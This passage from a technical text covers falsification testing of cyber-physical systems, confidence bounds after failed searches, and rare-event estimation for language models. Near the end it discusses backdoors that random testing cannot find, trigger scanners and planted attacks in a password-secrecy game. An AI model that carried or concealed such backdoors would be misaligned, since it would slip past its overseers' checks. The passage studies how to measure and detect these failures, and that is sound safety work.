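In the two cases where random sampling was S-TaLiRo's best method, the new method needed only about one fewer simulation in one and three fewer in the other. It reduced the number of simulations most on the requirement with the 4,000 rpm limit, but took 9.1 seconds of computing time on average, compared with S-TaLiRo's 4.9, because fitting the Gaussian processes took longer than the simulations it avoided. The method is therefore most useful for slow simulators.

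### Evolutionary search with a surrogate

An *evolutionary search* keeps a population of inputs. In each round it changes some of them at random, often combines parts of different ones, runs the system on the results and keeps those with the lowest scores. It may need thousands of runs, and 2,500 one-hour simulations take more than three months.

A surrogate that predicts scores can reduce the number of simulations. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026) uses one to decide which simulations to skip. Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 12 for an input, with an estimated error of 5. The true score should lie between 7 and 17, so the input probably meets the requirement, and the method skips the simulation. If the prediction is 3, the range from −2 to 8 includes violations, so the method runs the simulator. Because the error is an estimate, the method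 can miss violations.

Jodat's case studies include industrial models, a network router and a driving system in the BeamNG simulator. The thesis reports that the approach reduces the number of simulator runs. It also covers *flaky* simulators, in which the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. A single negative score may not establish a violation there, so the tester should repeat the run.

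The tool ARIsTEO is designed for models that take hours to simulate. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers an annual competition between falsification tools, ARIsTEO runs the real model to get training data, fits a surrogate, and runs the entire search on the surrogate with S-TaLiRo. Like MLCheck, it then checks the violation it finds against the real model and uses false alarms to improve the surrogate.

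In the competition, ARIsTEO began with a single run of the real model. Its surrogate computed each output as a weighted sum of a few earlier outputs and inputs. Such a surrogate is quick to fit and run, but it cannot exactly reproduce abrupt changes such as gear shifts.

### Reinforcement learning

The methods described so far choose the whole input signal before the run starts. *Reinforcement learning* can instead train a program, called an agent, to choose the input step by step in response to what the system does. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to choose inputs that lead to a high total reward.

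The score of a whole run does not show which steps brought it closer to a violation. CRLFal, a tool that first entered the competition in 2026, addresses this with a monitor that uses the run so far to estimate how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. This estimate is the reward for training two networks. The *actor* reads the system's current outputs and chooses the next input, and the *critic* predicts the total reward that will follow from that choice.

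CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations, while ARIsTEO could use up to 1,500. CRLFal's agent learns during the search, so its 100 simulations include both training and testing.

### Black-box checking

A Gaussian process fitted to the scores of one requirement is of little direct use for another. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, notes that the same is true of reinforcement learning. This is a drawback when engineers want to test many versions of a requirement, for example because they have not settled on a speed limit.

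*Black-box checking* learns how the system behaves, independently of any requirement. The result is a *Mealy machine*, a model with finitely many states in which each input produces an output and leads to a next state. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, divide the method into three phases:

1. *Learning*: run the system on chosen input sequences and build a machine that reproduces the outputs.
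2. *Synthesis*: use a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of the machine, to look for a sequence that violates the requirement.
3. *Validation*: run that sequence on the real system. If it violates the requirement there too, it is a witness. If not, use it to correct the machine. If the model checker found no violation, look for inputs on which the machine and the system differ, and correct the machine with those.

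Waga's tool, FalCAuN, uses the robustness score in the validation phase. If the real system can violate a requirement and the machine cannot, the two differ on any input that produces the violation. FalCAuN therefore uses a genetic algorithm to search low-scoring inputs for ones on which the system and the machine behave differently.

To keep the machine finite, Waga allowed only four inputs at each step, with each pedal either fully released or fully pressed. A run of 30 steps still has 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible input sequences. The model checker can cover all of them, but only on the learned machine.

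Waga compared FalCAuN with Breach, a falsification tool that minimises the score with the evolutionary method CMA-ES. Each test used a family of similar requirements for the transmission. The table shows the number of requirements in each family for which each method found a violation, averaged over ten trials. The two columns for black-box checking differ only in how the validation phase looks for differences.

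| Family of requirements | Size | Random sampling | Breach | Black-box checking, random | Black-box checking, score-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Speed stays above a limit in third gear | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Speed stays low up to step 26, or is high at step 28 | 9 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Engine speed does not drop sharply in one step | 6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
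| A gear stays engaged for a while after each shift | 12 | 0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The score contributed little to these results, since black-box checking found almost as many violations when the validation phase used random inputs. Much of black-box checking's advantage over Breach may come from the restriction to extreme pedal positions, because Breach had to search the positions in between too. Breach also had less time on some families of requirements. It had 15 minutes per requirement, or 90 minutes for a family of six, whereas FalCAuN had four hours per family and averaged 134 minutes on the six requirements about drops in engine speed.

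FalCAuN's speed advantage is clearest when there are many similar requirements. For 36 versions of one requirement, FalCAuN and Breach both found 31 violations, but FalCAuN took 8 minutes and Breach took 36 minutes.

The learned machines were only rough copies of the transmission. Waga used ten machines learned for those 36 versions to look for violations of new requirements. For "speed stays below 90", all ten machines produced a violating input, but only five of these inputs also violated the requirement on the transmission itself. For three more complicated requirements, the machines produced 24 inputs, and none caused a violation on the transmission, although most came close.

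The fixed time steps are another limitation. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain that FalCAuN cannot handle requirements with very short time limits, such as 0.05 seconds, because it would need too many steps.

Shijubo and colleagues extend the method to systems that behave partly at random, such as a device on an unreliable wireless network. The learned model includes probabilities, and the search looks for the way of choosing inputs that makes a given behaviour most likely. The validation phase runs the system many times and tests statistically whether the behaviour occurs as often as the model predicts.

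### Where scores mislead

A search guided by a score can get stuck in flat regions, just as gradient search can. Outputs that take only a few values, such as the gear, often cause these regions. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) gives an example in which a violation requires a speed above 50 in the first ten seconds, first gear at some point in the next ten, and fourth gear in the last ten. CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because all the inputs it tried near its starting point had the same score.

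Quantities on different scales cause another problem. Suppose the speed must stay below 120 and the engine below 4,750 rpm. In a run that peaks at a speed of 100 and 4,600 rpm, the margins are 20 and 150, so the score is the smaller margin, 20. If the next run peaks at 4,720 rpm with the same speed, the engine is within 1% of its limit, but the score is still 20. Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this case. The score then falls from 0.032 to 0.006, so the search can favor the second run, which is closer to a violation.

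Even without a difference in scale, one clause can mask another. Ernst and Fejlek used CMA-ES to look for a run in which the engine reaches 4,770 rpm and drops to 1,000 or below within a second. With 2,500 simulations per search, 12 of 50 searches succeeded. They then added a second clause about the car's speed. Every input that violated the original requirement also violated the combined one, so the task was no harder in principle, but none of the searches succeeded. The combined requirement's score is the lower of the two clauses' scores, so whenever the speed clause has the lower score, the search gets no information about the engine.

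Silvetti and colleagues reduce masking by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each clause. If the models give probabilities of 90% and 80% that two clauses hold, the method multiplies them to get a 72% chance that both hold, and so a 28% chance that at least one fails. This treats the clauses as independent, which they may not be. In an artificial example, one clause came close to being violated but never was, and the other was violated in narrow regions elsewhere. Finding a violation took 17 runs on average with separate models and 55 with a single model of the combined score, because the single model led the search to keep testing inputs where the first clause had a low score.

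A requirement of the form "if A, then B" can also waste runs, because it holds automatically whenever A is false. Silvetti and colleagues therefore first look for inputs that make A true and then search among them for one that makes B false. For one such requirement, this raised the share of tested inputs that made A true from 43% to 87%.

The tool ATheNA also lets engineers use their own knowledge, by combining the robustness score with a second score that they design for each requirement. For the requirement that the speed stay below 120, the second score favors full throttle and no braking. For two of the requirements about gear shifts, ATheNA's developers used only the second score. They designed these scores by reverse-engineering the models, which a tester with only black-box access cannot do.

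### Covering the outputs without a score

Ernst and Fejlek's own method, Output Space Exploration, searches for inputs that make the system produce as many different output signals as possible, then checks whether any of those signals violates a requirement. It does not use a score. Unlike the surrogate-based methods that start from a chosen output, it works directly on the real system or its simulator.

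The method stores every run and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random point consisting of a time and an output value, such as a speed of 80 after 20 seconds. The value may lie slightly outside the range observed so far.
2. Find the stored run that comes closest to this point.
3. Change that run's input signal at random.
4. Run the system on the new signal and store the result.

Step 2 favours unusual runs. Suppose four stored runs had speeds of 10, 12, 14 and 60 after 20 seconds, and the random value lies between 0 and 100. The run with a speed of 60 is closest to every value above 37, so the method picks it 63% of the time. It picks the run with a speed of 12 only 2% of the time. This preference is called the *Voronoi bias*, because the region closer to one given point than to any other is called that point's Voronoi region.

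A single point shows little of a signal's shape, so in some rounds the method picks two or three points and looks for the run that comes closest to all of them together. In tests on a simple system whose output must first rise above 6 and later fall below −6, or the reverse, searches with two or three points found violations, while searches with single points never did.

Ernst and Fejlek compared their method with two kinds of random testing on 74 requirements for three systems, running ten searches for each requirement. *Uniform random* testing makes every input value equally likely. *Non-uniform random* testing chooses the lowest and highest values most often, then the midpoint, then the quarter points, and it chooses signals with few changes more often than signals with many. The table shows the number of successful searches.

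| System | Searches | Uniform random | Non-uniform random | Output Space Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integrator | 160 | 34 | 147 | 143 |
| Automatic transmission | 400 | 237 | 359 | 385 |
| Five cars, each following the one ahead | 180 | 36 | 179 | 175 |

Output Space Exploration did clearly better than uniform random testing but only about as well as non-uniform random testing. On the transmission, when the engine had to drop from 4,770 to 1,000 rpm, Output Space Exploration succeeded in six of ten searches and non-uniform testing in none. But for a requirement that limits the speed while the engine stays below 2,700 rpm, non-uniform testing succeeded every time and Output Space Exploration only three times.

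The results also depend on which outputs the method tries to cover. In tests with up to 10,000 simulations per search and single points, exploring the transmission's speed and gear together gave 385 successes, compared with 339 for the gear alone. So a tester working without a score still has to decide which outputs matter, but can use one set of runs for any number of requirements.

### Choosing a baseline

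For the requirement that the speed stay below 120, uniform random testing found a violation in none of ten searches, while non-uniform random testing found one in all ten. To see how this can happen, suppose a violation requires the throttle to be in its top tenth and the brake in its bottom tenth for four consecutive five-second periods. Uniform sampling achieves this with probability 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million. If each pedal is instead either fully pressed or fully released in each period, with equal probability, the chance is 1 in 256.

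A learning method that beats uniform random testing on this model may therefore have learned little more than to press the throttle and not brake. To show that the learning helps, an experiment should also compare the method with random testing biased toward extreme values.

A similar dispute arose in *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many altered inputs to find crashes. In *neural program smoothing*, a network learns to predict which parts of a program an input will reach, and the fuzzer uses the network's gradients to choose which bytes to change. The developers of the first such tool, NEUZZ, reported in 2019 that it did much better than ordinary fuzzers. In 2023, Maria-Irina Nicolae, Max Eisele and Andreas Zeller repeated the comparison on a large scale and found that the original claims did not hold and that ordinary fuzzers almost always did better. NEUZZ's developers replied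 that bugs in the new experiments had caused this result. A comparison can therefore depend as much on how well the researchers set up each tool as on the methods themselves.

### ARCH-COMP

Since 2017, developers of falsification tools have compared them in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that test and verify systems combining software and physical processes. Eight tools, including ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal and FalCAuN, took part in the falsification category in 2026. The benchmarks include the transmission, the five cars, a pacemaker and an F-16 whose controller must keep it from hitting the ground.

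Each team runs its tool on its own computers and submits the inputs it found. An organiser then reruns these inputs to confirm that they violate the requirements. The competition introduced this independent check in 2021, and *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* notes that it uncovered several issues, including configuration errors.

Most tasks have two versions. In one, the teams choose the form of the input signals, and in the other, the organisers fix the number of control points. The fixed version gives a fairer comparison of search methods, because a good choice of signal can make a violation much easier to find. Under the rules, teams should not use knowledge of the solutions when they choose the form of the signals. ATheNA's hand-designed numbers also contain this kind of knowledge, so its results partly reflect the skill of the engineers who wrote them.

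The field has too few benchmarks, so the organisers added five artificial ones in 2025. This shortage also limits the research described above. Silvetti's group and Waga each tested their methods only on the transmission, a two-input model that many researchers have studied for years. Their success rates do not carry over directly to a driving simulator, where a test may also have to specify the road, the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles.

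## What a search that finds nothing shows

In the transmission tests, ten searches with uniform random inputs found no run in which the speed exceeded 120, although other methods found such runs every time. A single input that reaches a target proves that the target is reachable, but a failed search leaves the question open unless a proof, such as a certified bound, covers the whole domain. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, accept this asymmetry for neural networks and offer a statistical estimate when a search finds no violation. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, reports that practitioners ask what they can conclude from a fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs.

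### The 3/N bound

Random testing does give a limit on how often the target occurs. Suppose each run hits the target with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that N runs all miss is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After N runs without a hit, the hit rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs, this limit is 0.1%. The 99% confidence limit is about 4.6/N.

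The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system's true rate is below 3/N. If the true rate were above 3/N, fewer than 5% of such test series would end without a hit.

A target can also be reachable even if very few inputs hit it. In the two-unit network, 0.00375% of the square gives an output of 0.99 or more, so 3,000 random draws have an 89% chance of all missing it. A tester who sees only misses would be right to conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, but wrong to conclude that the target is unreachable. A rate just under 0.1% would produce about 1,000 hits in a million uses.

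### What the bound leaves out

The rate p depends on the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose the tester draws both inputs of the two-unit network between 0 and 0.7. The target f ≥ 0.5 requires x2 ≥ 0.75, so even a million runs produce no hit, and the bound is 0.0003%. This bound is correct for the smaller square, where the true rate is zero, but the rate on the whole unit square is 9.4%.

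An adversary can choose inputs instead of drawing them from the tester's distribution. Someone who knows one witness can submit it every time, making the hit rate 100%. If a backdoor checks for a valid digital signature, random testing would practically never produce one, so the bound would be true but useless against an adversary who has one.

The formula requires independent runs, but in a guided search each run depends on earlier results. In the two-unit network, a gradient search that starts at (0.2, 0.3) never moves, so 3,000 steps test the same input 3,000 times. Putting N = 3,000 into the formula would give a limit of 0.1% for f ≥ 0.5, about 94 times too low. Independent restarts make the formula valid again, but it then limits the share of starting points from which that particular search reaches the target. If 3,000 searches from random starting points all fail, that share is below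 0.1%. A method that cannot cross flat regions may fail from every start even when the target is common.

Language models can violate the independence assumption even without guided search. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model's successive replies are not always independent, and that standard estimates are invalid when they are not.

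For fuzzing, *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the next input will take a program path that no earlier input took. In one campaign this was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, so the fuzzer would need about 50 million more inputs to find a new path. The estimate does not bound the number of bugs, since an input can also crash the program on a path that earlier inputs took.

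### Importance sampling

Ruling out a rate of one in a billion by plain sampling takes three billion clean runs. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing inputs from a second distribution q, which favours the target, and correcting for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x, the estimate is

(1/N) · the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that hit the target.

For the target f ≥ 0.99, we can restrict sampling to the small square where both inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. This square contains the whole preimage, which fills 37.5% of it. The square has an area of 0.0001, so each hit counts as 0.0001. A thousand runs therefore give about 375 hits and an estimate of 0.375 × 0.0001 = 0.00375%, with a typical error of 4% of that value. Plain sampling would need about 16 million runs for the same accuracy.

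This works because q covers the whole preimage. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that the estimate can be far too low when q misses part of it. In their example, the input follows a standard bell curve and the system fails at both ends. If it fails above 4 and below −3, the true failure probability is about 0.138%, nearly all of it from the lower end. A tester who knows only about the upper end centres q on 4 and gets an estimate of about 0.003%, which is 44 times too low. The sampler almost never samples the lower end, so the results agree closely and the usual error estimate looks acceptable.

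Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to draw a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability that an input falls in it. A poor classifier makes the limit higher than necessary but still valid. This guarantee assumes that raising an input never turns a failure into a success, which is not true of many systems.

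The method can be accurate in tests where the answer is known. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adapts q to the system's state at each step of a run and reports a bias below 10%.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces to Kahn and Harris in 1951, turns one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that rises towards the target. For f ≥ 0.99, one can use f itself as the score and set intermediate levels at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95:

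| Step | Share of the previous set |
|---|---|
| All inputs to f ≥ 0.5 | 9.375% |
| f ≥ 0.5 to f ≥ 0.8 | 16% |
| f ≥ 0.8 to f ≥ 0.95 | 6.25% |
| f ≥ 0.95 to f ≥ 0.99 | 4% |

The product of the four shares is 0.00375%, the correct answer, and a few hundred samples are enough for a fair estimate of each. The adaptive version that Webb and colleagues apply to neural networks chooses the levels as it goes:

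1. Draw N random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the inputs, such as the top tenth, lies above it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting every change that takes it below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the target, then multiply the shares.

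If the target is unreachable, the search would never end on its own. For the target f ≥ 1.1, for example, the levels would keep rising towards 1. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. They then call the violation "probably-unsatisfiable", which is weaker than a proof.

Splitting can miss failures too. If a region's scores are low except for a narrow spike of high ones, the method discards the whole region at the first level unless an early sample lands on the spike. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, like importance sampling, can underestimate a probability without any sign of the error. However, splitting does not need a good q in advance, and *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes its ability to find quite different kinds of failure as an advantage.

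### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether such estimates work for text. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. They estimated how often a given token is the model's most probable next token. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to get the true frequencies, then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

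Two of the methods used forms of importance sampling to look for prompts that produce the token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such a prompt. It records the model's last internal vector for each random prompt, splits each vector into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of them would produce the token. The count is right only if the two parts vary independently.

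Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and all three beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies. Someone who wants to estimate an unknown frequency cannot do this. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without that step and added GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to the internal vectors:

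| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no prompt |
| QLD | Too high, most of all for the rarest tokens |
| GA-AMLS | Less bias, but more scatter from token to token |

When over- and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate. The true frequencies are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

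Wu and Hilton describe a case where methods like QLD have a clear advantage in principle. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, so importance sampling returns zero. Treating the hash as random immediately gives the right probability, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Even when a search finds no input that produces a given output, we can still estimate well how often that output occurs if we understand how the system works.

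These experiments cover single tokens from very small models. For whole replies, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the prompt, samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and then reweights the replies. It reports estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful reply 95% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and uses more of its samples on partial replies that look more likely to lead to the rare output. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier estimates for language models have no guarantee of accuracy.

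### Forecasting from near misses

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that events nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from tests in which nothing went wrong. A prompt that produced a harmless reply may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one, and the researchers base their predictions on these probabilities instead of a count of failures.

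The method extrapolates from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. It assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. If the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers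 assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their prompts to the model.

The forecast did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example that Schwarzer and Niekum chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

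One cause they identify is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set. If 0.32% of prompts are of a dangerous kind, 44 test prompts contain none of them about 87% of the time, but 891 later prompts contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and no method of extending the trend in those scores can account for the dangerous kind. This can happen even when both sets are drawn from the same distribution.

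### Calibrating a search with planted faults

A search that finds nothing is more informative if we know how often the search method finds faults that exist. To measure this, testers plant known faults in the system, run the method without giving it their locations, and count how many it finds. Mutation testing does this for software, and the Trojan Detection Challenge did it for triggers in language models.

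Suppose a method finds 8 of 10 planted faults. Its estimated success rate is 80%, but with only ten trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. If the true rate were 44%, the method would find eight or more faults with a probability of 2.5%, and if it were 97%, the method would find eight or fewer with about the same probability. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to 71–87%. Even finding all 10 of 10 would show only that the rate is above 74% with 95% confidence.

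This matters for what a clean result means. Say that before the search, a fault of this kind seemed as likely as not. If the method finds such faults with probability s, the probability that one is still there after a failed search is

(1 − s)/(2 − s).

At s = 80% this is 17%, and at the two ends of the interval it is 36% and about 3%. A clean result can therefore be fairly weak or quite strong evidence, and ten planted faults are too few to tell which.

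The interval also assumes that the planted faults are independent samples of the faults that matter. Ten copies of one mistake are closer to one trial than to ten. Success rates differ between kinds of fault, as Magneto's did between wrong operators and wrong input limits, so the average depends on how many of each kind the testers plant. Likewise, a scanner's success with planted trigger strings is a poor guide to how well it finds backdoors that respond to a type of task.

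Running the same method on planted and natural cases can show whether results on the first carry over to the second. Schwarzer and Niekum planted rare attacks in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and fine-tuned the model to make forecasts of its worst failures more accurate. Their main method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. When they first tried it on natural toxic prompts, the models' replies collapsed, apparently because a penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour acted on the wrong token. A gentler version, with the penalty on the right token, cut the error by a factor of 4.4 on a harder password game and 3.2 on the natural prompts. The test on natural prompts was needed to show that the planted attacks were a reasonable guide to the natural ones for that version.
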